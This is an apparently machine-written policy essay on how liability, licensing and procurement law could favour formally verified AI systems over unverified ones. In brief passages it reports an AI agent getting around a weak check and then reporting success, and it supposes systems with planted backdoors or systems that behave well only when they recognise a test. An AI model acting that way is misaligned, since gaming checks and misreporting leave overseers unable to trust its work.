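# Liability, licensing and procurement rules that favor verified over unverified AI systems

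## Guaranteed-safe AI and the case for promoting it through domestic law

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to engineering in which an AI system comes with a guaranteed limit on the probability that it causes some unacceptable outcome, backed by a proof or calculation that other people can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They had in mind systems at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and they argued that above some level of risk the developer should have to show that a system is safe.

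Companies do not build their general-purpose models this way. A country could change the financial incentives without a treaty by making developers liable for more of the harm that unverified systems cause, requiring a license before anyone puts AI in charge of a power grid, and favoring verified systems in government purchasing. A verified system here is one that has passed whatever check the relevant rule requires, which may be much weaker than a mathematical proof.

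### What the guarantee consists of

Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed-safe system has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks, with a proof or a probability bound, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose a small neural network sets the mix of hot and cold water in a shower. The world model would be a set of equations giving the temperature at the shower head for every valve position, with ranges for how hot the boiler may run and how far the cold pressure may drop when somebody flushes a toilet. The specification might be that the water never exceeds 45°C. The verifier would then have to show that, for any boiler temperature and cold pressure within those ranges, no setting the network can choose breaks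 the limit. Without the world model, an engineer could prove things about the network's commands to the valve but not about the temperature of the water. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds however the developer produced the AI, even if nobody can interpret its inner workings.

The formal definition of a guaranteed-safe system has four parts: a policy π, a world model m, a specification ψ and a verifier V. The policy gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because nobody can justify a single distribution for some outcomes, such as how a particular person will behave. The specification assigns each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates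 that value. The system qualifies if the value falls in a range that someone has set as permissible.

Choosing the specification is a political matter, since under the definition it should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A harder requirement is that the world model cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of including too much. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for a system that deals with the public or the economy, where the model would have to come from machine learning. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate prediction does not make such a model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*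 (2026) presents a vision of learned models that people can also analyze formally, with early results that support it.

An imperfect world model still supports a guarantee, but a weaker one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe in the model for n steps. The system then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 100,000, that lower bound is about 99% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over 100,000. This is one reason they suggest that operators deploy a system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

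### How it differs from testing

Developers of advanced models rely heavily on testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behavior before release. Red-teamers find real faults, which developers fix, but a search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that none exist. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that testers have no practical way of finding unless they know the trigger.

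Testing can also produce a numerical estimate of risk. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. This is modest evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. The estimate also stops being reliable when conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The method would fail altogether for a system that could recognize a test and behaved well only then. In the shower example, a thousand safe mornings are evidence only about similar mornings, while the proof also covers a morning when the boiler runs hot and somebody flushes, provided both stay within their stated ranges.

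A proof rests on assumptions, just as a test does, but the developer has to write the proof's assumptions down in the world model, where a regulator or a competitor's engineers can dispute them one at a time. For a legal rule, this may be the more useful property. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) can draw on experiments as well as theory. They rank world models, specifications and verifiers on scales where only the upper grades count as guaranteed-safe.

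### Why firms would not do this unprompted

Verification is expensive because even fairly simple properties of ordinary software have taken scarce specialists a great deal of time to verify. The best-known success is HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attack by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Ammann, who directs the program on mathematical guarantees for AI at the British government research funder ARIA, acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system.

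Guaranteed-safe AI may also limit what a firm can sell. David Dalrymple, who ran the ARIA program before Ammann, estimated in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that tasks people could specify tightly enough to have a single correct answer generate around 5 to 12% of GDP. The figure is a guess, and it concerns a stricter arrangement than the 2024 definition, with a superintelligent system locked in a container and allowed to give out only such answers. But Dalrymple is a leading advocate of the approach, and even he called the restriction severe.

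The firm bears these costs but collects only part of the benefit. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. Contracts shift further losses away from the developer, because software companies sell their products as is and disclaim liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts how courts ended this practice long ago for physical goods.

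Firms have the least incentive to pay for proofs when the harm would fall on strangers, but they do pay when their own customers would bear the harm and notice it. Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview for The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned that Amazon's customers can rely on a proof that nobody can break out of one customer's container and interfere with another's.

The cost gap between verified and unverified systems could narrow by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer must pay for thorough testing again with every new system, whereas existing specifications and proof methods can be reused for the next system at much lower cost. AI may also make the proofs cheaper, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) bets it will. If the gap does narrow, the law would need to offer verified systems a large advantage only at the start. But cheaper proofs would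 not help with tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

### Three tools

Liability applies after harm has happened. In most accident cases the standard is negligence, under which the victim recovers only by showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a person hit by flying rubble from nearby dynamite blasting and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbor's pet tiger. The standard matters for verification because a developer can usually satisfy negligence law by following established practice, which for AI does not include formal guarantees. A strictly liable developer gains from any precaution that prevents harm, including ones its competitors have never tried. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability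 for AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable, with an exemption for systems that their developers can show to be safe and controllable.

Licensing applies before harm occurs, since a developer or operator may not build, sell or use a system until it has satisfied an authority. Aguirre proposes tiers that run from simple notification to quantitative guarantees of safety before development begins. A narrower version would cover only AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supply and dams. A technical argument for starting there is that the systems whose failure would be worst are often among the easier ones to specify. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that many of the problems engineers can define well are in critical infrastructure.

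Government purchasing rules also take effect before harm occurs, but they prohibit nothing. An agency buying software can require verification from all bidders or give verified systems an advantage in scoring. A firm that declines loses at most that sale and can still sell to everyone else. Such a preference is therefore easy for a government to adopt, but firms can also easily ignore it, and its influence depends on the government's share of the relevant market.

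Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these considerations conflict. Developers understand their own models better than an agency does, which favors liability. But a bad enough accident would bankrupt the company that caused it, and a company has little reason to fear damages beyond what it can pay, which favors rules that apply before harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone. Liability law can also work much like a license. Weil suggests compulsory insurance, under which a developer could not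 deploy a system without either an insurer or enough capital of its own to cover the risk.

### Why domestic law

The guaranteed-safe program began as an international plan. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that his work from 2022 until 2025 assumed that researchers would find a safe way to use powerful AI and that international coordination would then bring every major developer to adopt it. He no longer thinks the second step is feasible, mainly because China's reported effort to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment has made a mutual slowdown unattractive. Ammann likewise wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement had become less likely. Both responded by redirecting their effort toward tools that make society harder to attack, not toward domestic incentives. Other people have concluded that national law should take the place of a treaty.

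Proponents have three reasons for working through domestic law. National rules don't need a rival's consent. Courts and safety agencies already exist, and in the United States state courts can develop liability law without waiting for Congress. National rules may also come sooner, though this varies with the tool. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, by Aguirre's count. He prefers to begin with liability because legislators can clarify who pays without first writing detailed technical standards. Even light domestic laws can be slow to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Weil also expects case-by-case rulings to come too slowly, so he wants a statute. On this view, firms respond to the liability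 they expect, so a clear law could change their behavior before anyone won a lawsuit.

A law passed quickly might also come before the technology is ready. Dalrymple forecast in 2022 that the research would take five to ten years, and the ARIA program expects usable tools at the end of 2027. Until then, outside a few well-understood domains, a rule requiring full guarantees would reward something firms cannot yet supply.

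### The argument in five premises

The package combines Dalrymple and colleagues' engineering goal, Weil's economic case for strict liability, and Aguirre's scheme for joining liability to licenses. On procurement, Aguirre proposes a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, in which the state would pay for verified code but not necessarily prefer it in ordinary contracts. He also treats national measures as a beginning, to be followed by international limits on computing power, and Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve international coordination. The claim that domestic rules could be enough is therefore stronger than what they assert, and it holds only if all five of the following are true.

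1. A law can define verification, and somebody can check it. This is plausible for a shower that must stay below 45°C. It is much less so for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because "harmful" has no agreed formal meaning.

2. The rules make unverified systems costlier than verified ones. A liability rule that victims seldom invoke, or a license that every applicant receives, would leave the two on nearly equal terms.

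3. The difference is large enough to change what firms build. A company that expects to earn far more from a general AI agent (a system that pursues many kinds of goals over many steps with little human direction) than from a narrow verified product may simply absorb the penalty.

4. The rules reach the products that compete at home. If foreign suppliers can sell unverified systems to the same customers without facing the same costs, the rules penalize domestic firms and leave the customers no safer.

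5. The danger left from systems abroad is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that solving the technical problem is not sufficient unless the whole world implements the solution. Aguirre adds that developers can generally escape a local ban by moving, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability regimes confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for harm that crosses borders. A country could get everything else right and still suffer an accident, or lose a race, that began under somebody else's law.

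## What a law could accept as proof that an AI system is safe

A rule that favors verified systems needs a definition of verification that an official can apply. "Formally verified" is too loose, because it can mean anything from a proof that a system matches a full description of its behavior to a proof that a program never returns a negative number.

Suppose a company sells a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work. One neural network detects people in camera images, another plans the route, and an ordinary program called the controller turns the plan into commands for the motors and brakes. To get whatever advantage the law gives verified systems, the company could offer five grades of evidence.

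### Five grades of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes about the robot | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | The robot behaved acceptably in the situations the company tried | Those situations resemble real warehouses, and the company reported every result |
| An independent audit of procedures | The company followed a stated process for design, testing and handling faults | Following that process produces safe robots |
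| A reviewed safety case | Outside experts accepted the company's argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use | The argument covers every serious hazard |
| A probability bound relative to a world model | In the model, the chance of an injury is below a stated figure | The model, and the probabilities in it, match the warehouse |
| A machine-checked proof that the system meets its specification | The controller obeys a precise rule for every input the model allows | The rule is the right one, the model is accurate, and the proof checker works |

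Tests are run on the actual machine, but a claim about rare failures needs a great many of them to support it. If the detector misses a person with probability p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. To support a claimed miss rate of one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without a miss, in conditions typical of its customers' warehouses. The company also chooses the trials and has a reason to choose easy ones.

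An independent auditor reduces that conflict of interest. She might check that the company kept its test images apart from its training images and investigated the faults that customers reported. But a company can follow a poor procedure faithfully, and the law can define the audit too narrowly. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behavior, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

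A safety case starts from a claim, such as that the robot is safe in warehouses with trained staff, and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Reviewers look for gaps, such as a failure to consider how the brakes work on a wet floor. The risk that both the company and the reviewers miss a hazard depends partly on how mature the science is. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

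To bound the probability that a system fails, engineers estimate how often each component fails and calculate how the failures combine. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. A camera and a laser scanner that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if shelving hides somebody from both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the true rate is at least a hundred times higher, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the failures are not independent. A statute would also have to say which kind of bound counts. Dalrymple and colleagues accept estimates that approach a true upper bound with more computation, and such an estimate could still be too low when the company submits it.

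A machine-checked proof is the only grade of evidence in which a computer checks every step of the reasoning. The checker can be a small program, and it works the same way regardless of who wrote the proof. As Ammann points out, people can therefore use an AI to search for proofs without trusting the AI. The mistakes that remain are mostly in the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

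Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often "verified" code has a meaningful specification. They rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified Python programs, using a recent version of Anthropic's Claude model. On one standard set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those stated no property that the result should have, and only 1.9% linked the proof to a separately written specification. A program without this link isn't necessarily wrong, since a programmer can also state the property within the program itself. Even in the team's own system, which requires the link, 11 to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

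So higher-grade evidence is not always more useful. A machine-checked proof that a robot's controller never divides by zero is less useful to a warehouse worker than a careful safety case. Legislators would do better to name the property they care about first, and then the grade of evidence they want for it.

### A valid proof and an injured worker

Suppose the company obtains a machine-checked proof that its robot never moves fast near a detected person. In the world model, the robot's top speed is 2 meters per second, its brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and then slow it by at least 2 meters per second every second, and people walk no faster than 1.6 meters per second. The robot can therefore stop within 1.2 seconds and 0.2 × 2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.4 meters. A person walking toward it can cover another 1.9 meters in that time. The specification therefore requires the controller to brake whenever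 the detector reports a person within 3.5 meters, and to keep the robot still until the person has moved away. The verifier confirms that the controller does so for every possible sequence of detector reports and route plans.

A worker kneels behind a pallet to pick up something she dropped. The detector, which the company trained mostly on pictures of people standing, reports nobody. The robot comes around the corner at full speed and breaks her leg. The proof is still correct, because it covers only what the controller does when the detector reports a person.

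The company could rewrite the specification to cover all people, detected or not. The verifier would then need a world model that relates people to camera images, but nobody can write down every image that a kneeling worker might produce. In practice the model would contain a miss rate, which would have to come from trials. The guarantee would become a probability bound, and the 300,000 trials would be its weakest part.

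A sensible certificate for this robot would therefore combine different grades of evidence. The company would supply a proof for the controller, measurements for the brakes and a statistical bound for the detector. It would also write a safety case to connect this evidence and explain what happens when an assumption fails.

### What legislators would have to settle

The company had a strong incentive to write "detected person" into the specification, because those words made the proof possible. If developers alone choose the specification and the world model, the law rewards them for making narrow promises. An agency or an accredited private assessor could approve both instead. The assessor would need to know more about warehouses than about logic. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely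 hard", even as AI speeds up the search for proofs.

Drafting formal specifications has become cheap. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a tool that writes them for existing programs in about 28 minutes and for $0.62 each. It contrasts this with the five months that people spent specifying and verifying a single parser for security certificates. But a specification derived from existing code may describe a bug as if it were intended behavior, so an official would still have to read it.

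A proof applies to one exact version of a program. The certificate could identify that version by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes when anybody alters the file. It should also state whether the proof covers the source code or the machine code that the robot runs, because compilers can introduce bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the machine code of a complete Linux program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

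The hardware is harder to check. A buyer has no simple way to confirm that her machine matches the one in the proof and has no defective or altered parts. Someone using a chatbot on a remote server cannot check at all. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the guaranteed-safe program, concludes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous, intensive inspection. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the program's unsolved problems.

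**Retraining.** The company will want to retrain its detector, especially after the accident. A change should void only the evidence that depended on the part that changed, because voiding the whole certificate would discourage the repair that the kneeling worker needed. The proof covers every possible route plan, so the company can retrain the planner as often as it likes. The miss rate was measured on the old detector, so it should lapse when the detector is retrained. It should also lapse when a customer rearranges the shelves or adds a night shift. Ammann suggests software that compares incoming observations with the world model while the system runs and flags anomalies. A statute could suspend the certificate when too many appear.

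Proof checkers are programs, and they have bugs. In August 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used checker, published two accounts of bugs that might have let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Under heavy human supervision, Claude models wrote one of the four and a proof of its consistency. A regulator could require several independently built checkers to accept a proof.

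AI-written proofs need further checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, calls a successful check an important signal but says readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing verified security software, describes an agent that got around a weak check and then reported success.

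**Inspection by a court.** The worker's lawyer would need the specification, the world model, the trial records behind the miss rate and the robot's log. Without the log, nobody could tell whether the detector missed her or the controller failed to brake, and the proof covers only the controller. The company may call much of this a trade secret. Ammann mentions cryptographic methods that let an outsider confirm a proof without seeing confidential material. These methods would not help a judge decide whether "detected person" was a fair specification, so the court would have to see at least the specification and the world model.

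### What engineers can verify in late 2026

Verifying conventional software now costs a small fraction of what it once did. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, and the CompCert compiler took six person-years. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus rent for several cloud computers. These expenses exclude their own labor, which included writing 6,058 prompts, some of them to decide how to design the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that costs for its own kind of software have fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

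The largest effort so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No person will read them, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the proof checker and study the properties that were proved.

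Benchmark scores depend heavily on how much of the work the test supplies:

- **Repairing proofs.** DafnyBench gives a model a program with its proof hints removed, and the model must restore enough of them for the verifier to accept it. The best score was about 68% in the original study and later reached 89% for a single model, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, raised it to 92.7%.
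- **Writing a program and proof from a specification.** In a 2025 benchmark, models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean.
- **Building a whole verified code repository.** Agents fully solved the task in 82 of 344 runs in *Vero* (2026). In five cases an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. This is harmless only if the specification included everything the user cared about.

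On this evidence, a proof for the warehouse robot's controller should be affordable, but testing would still be necessary. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encryption component that worked for only one set of parameters and another that derived its keys in the wrong order. Both passed the prover. Catching such defects required weaker checks, including test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications.

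Engineers can prove that a small neural network is safe when it controls something they can describe with equations. A common method uses a certificate, a mathematical function that is hard to find but easy to check. For the robot, the function could be the distance to the nearest detected person minus the distance needed to stop. If it starts above zero, and the controller never lets it fall below zero from any state, the robot always has room to stop. Checking this doesn't require simulating individual journeys. For more complicated systems, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

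The condition is hard to verify because it must hold in every state. A checker that divides the range of each variable into 100 parts must examine 100 million combinations with four variables and 10²⁰ with ten. Practical methods divide the space more efficiently, but Ammann still thinks it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She considers learned certificates a promising alternative.

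An unverified model can also work behind a verified safety monitor. The model proposes an action, and the monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe afterward. If not, the backup takes over. The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so the model can be any size. This is probably the most useful arrangement for a regulator today. Officials in the United States are looking at it for infrastructure. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes formal methods as a possible source of guaranteed boundaries around unpredictable AI. But a monitor relies on sensor readings, so the one in the warehouse would also have missed the kneeling worker.

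Large general models are still far from any comparable guarantee. In the recent successes, Claude wrote proofs about other software, and those proofs guarantee nothing about Claude itself. Engineers might prove that a general AI agent cannot send data outside a sealed computing environment, but they cannot prove that its advice to a user is harmless, which would also require a model of what the user will do with that advice.

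In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Drug companies get their bounds from trials on people, often without fully understanding how the drug works. The equivalent for AI would be a statistical bound from tests, with the added weakness that a system might recognize the tests and behave differently during them.

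### ARIA's change of course

The British program Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, was meant to show that such guarantees could work outside software. In its original 2024 thesis, the program promised to demonstrate frontier AI in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a planned machine-learning research team, and the program moved £18 million from that work to its verification tools. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA, he also thought the selection of a team would probably have ended with no winner.

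It also canceled the second phase of its projects on physical systems, though the first-phase teams may finish. One of those teams is modeling pharmaceutical supply chains and has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann's program now emphasizes cybersecurity and is funding eight projects in that area with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

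The May 2026 call for these projects set out eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team with full access to the work attacks it for a week, and both sides' findings shape the next target. The call's reason is that a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use. A statute could copy this procedure and grant a certificate only after a proof and an independent attack. By the end of 2027 the program should have produced good evidence about verified software, but it will have much less evidence to help an official judge a robot or a power grid.

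### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and nobody can reduce the world where accidents happen to symbols and rules. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and perfect software would remove only roughly 20% of the risk. Similarly, companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars and use formal methods for parts of the software, yet no car comes with a guarantee that it will not crash.

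Proof is even harder in biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes the same argument and adds that scientists do not even know what much of human RNA does.

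Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behavior in software and rules has theoretical limits as well as practical ones. Even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This counts against a guarantee for all systems, but much less against a proof for one chosen system, since engineers routinely solve particular cases of NP-complete problems.

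Defenders of the approach answer that most useful guarantees are narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. One of them, replying to his post, points out that the proposal for DNA synthesis machines was to prove that they cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which requires no model of the human body. However, this would not catch a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

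The defenders also argue that a model can be conservative. Engineers don't need to predict where a warehouse worker will go if they can bound how fast she moves. To allow for someone running at 6 meters per second, the robot would have to brake whenever a detected person was within 8.6 meters, which would make it nearly useless in a busy aisle. If the robot's top speed were only 0.5 meters per second, 2.9 meters would be enough. A conservative model can therefore support a sound guarantee, but the robot does less work.

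Being cautious about speed does not protect a person the detector misses. Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on provably safe systems, argues in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. The company could put the robot behind a fence and cut its power whenever the gate is open. The safety argument would then no longer depend on the detector, and an inspector could check the things it did depend on, such as the height of the fence and the switch on the gate.

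Another participant in that discussion accepts this for a program's own behavior but doubts that it extends to everything the program might affect. A proof can show that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests, anyone writing the proof would have to describe every system the program might reach. A general AI agent with internet access raises this problem constantly.

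The critics are right about open-ended systems, but the defenders have the better case for machines that can hurt people in only a few known ways. Even there, a customer who buys the fenced robot loses floor space and can't have people and robots share the aisles. *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the same problem for AI as a whole, arguing that verified tools are worth building but cannot compete with generally capable AI.

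## Strict liability for unverified autonomous systems

A company that makes warehouse robots can sell a fenced robot that an inspector can check, or one that shares the aisles with people, which its customers would prefer. Its choice depends partly on who pays when the unfenced robot injures someone. Under negligence the company pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

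### Care and activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared strict liability and negligence by the incentives they create to reduce accidents. His model leaves out the cost of running courts and assumes that nobody is averse to risk. In its simplest form, a firm spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the firm's spending on care plus victims' expected losses.

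A strictly liable firm pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total cost, without a court having to set that level. Under negligence, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the optimal level, the firm takes that much care and no more, because extra care would save it nothing. The two rules therefore produce the same level of care, provided the court sets the standard correctly.

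Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a dangerous activity they lead firms to do. Careful firms still have some accidents. Under negligence, a careful firm doesn't pay for them, so it ignores them when it decides how many robots to sell. A strictly liable firm does pay for them, so it sells a robot only if the sale is worth more than the combined cost of care and the remaining harm. But under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation may take less care themselves. Courts can correct this by reducing what careless victims receive.

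In this example with invented figures, a company runs an autonomous system that could cause an accident with $5 billion of harm. Ordinary testing costs $10 million a year and leaves a 1% annual chance of the accident. Verification costs $40 million and reduces that chance to 0.1%. The expected annual harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by $5 billion.

| $ million a year | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Company's cost under negligence, if courts accept testing as reasonable care | Company's cost under strict liability |
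|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Verification | 40 | 5 | 40 | 45 |

The company tests under negligence, where testing costs it 10 and verifying costs 40, but verifies under strict liability, where testing costs 60 and verifying costs 45. The example assumes the company could pay $5 billion, which many companies could not.

The case for strict liability depends largely on whether courts would accept testing alone as reasonable care. Verification costs an extra $30 million and prevents $45 million of expected harm, so a court that knew these figures should find a company negligent if it only tested. The company would then face a cost of $60 million if it only tested and $40 million if it verified, and negligence would work as well as strict liability. The argument for strict liability is that courts will not know these figures or ask for them.

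Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether an AI developer did the usual testing and fine-tuning, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Courts treat drivers the same way. When a driver runs somebody over in an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Choosing an unverified general model over a narrow verified one is much more like choosing an SUV than like speeding. In Shavell's terms, it is a decision about activity, which negligence law barely touches.

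The table's figures also illustrate this. Suppose the system earns the company $30 million a year before safety costs. Under negligence, the company tests the system and keeps $20 million, while strangers bear $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would lose $15 million even if it verified the system, so it withdraws the system. If the system earned $50 million, a strictly liable company would verify it and keep $5 million.

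Strict liability also avoids the need to define verification. The company saves $45 million in expected damages by making the accident less likely, whatever method it uses, and a certificate that guarantees very little saves it nothing. But the company has to estimate the risk itself. If its executives believe that testing leaves only a 0.5% chance of the accident, they expect a total cost of $35 million with testing and $45 million with verification, so they choose testing. In this example they verify only if they put the chance above 0.7%. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the firms that deploy most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

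### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting and storing explosives in populated areas. The doctrine comes from a Victorian English case in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The current Restatement, a summary of tort law that courts often follow, sets two conditions for strict liability. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. An older version also weighed the activity's value to the community, and some courts still do.

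Weil's case that frontier AI belongs on the list relies mainly on the first condition. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend, so a developer could follow every best practice and still leave a serious risk. Porcaro (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, based on the developers' own account of their products. Their models are getting better at breaking into computers, and the guardrails are bound to be imperfect, so some danger to digital infrastructure remains whatever anyone does.

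A judge would have several reasons to hesitate. The doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, as Porcaro acknowledges, while an AI system that breaks into computers mostly causes financial loss and theft of data. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts are reluctant to add to the list of activities it covers, and they usually stop holding a manufacturer strictly liable once it has sold the dangerous object. It's also unclear whether frontier AI counts as uncommon. Only a few companies train such models, but the Restatement's commentary treats power lines as common even where a single company runs them, because the lines are so widespread.

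Critics of the analogy add that everyone agrees blasting is dangerous, while experts disagree about frontier AI, and that AI benefits far more people than the company that makes it. This disagreement doesn't seem legally decisive to me, because the first condition concerns the risk itself, but it would make a cautious judge wait. A legislature could settle the matter by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

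### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act), a model bill that any US state could adopt. Under the bill, the legislature would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. The developer would then be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own.

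Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count toward these thresholds whether they come from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months. The infrastructure condition has no numerical threshold, so it's probably the easiest to meet.

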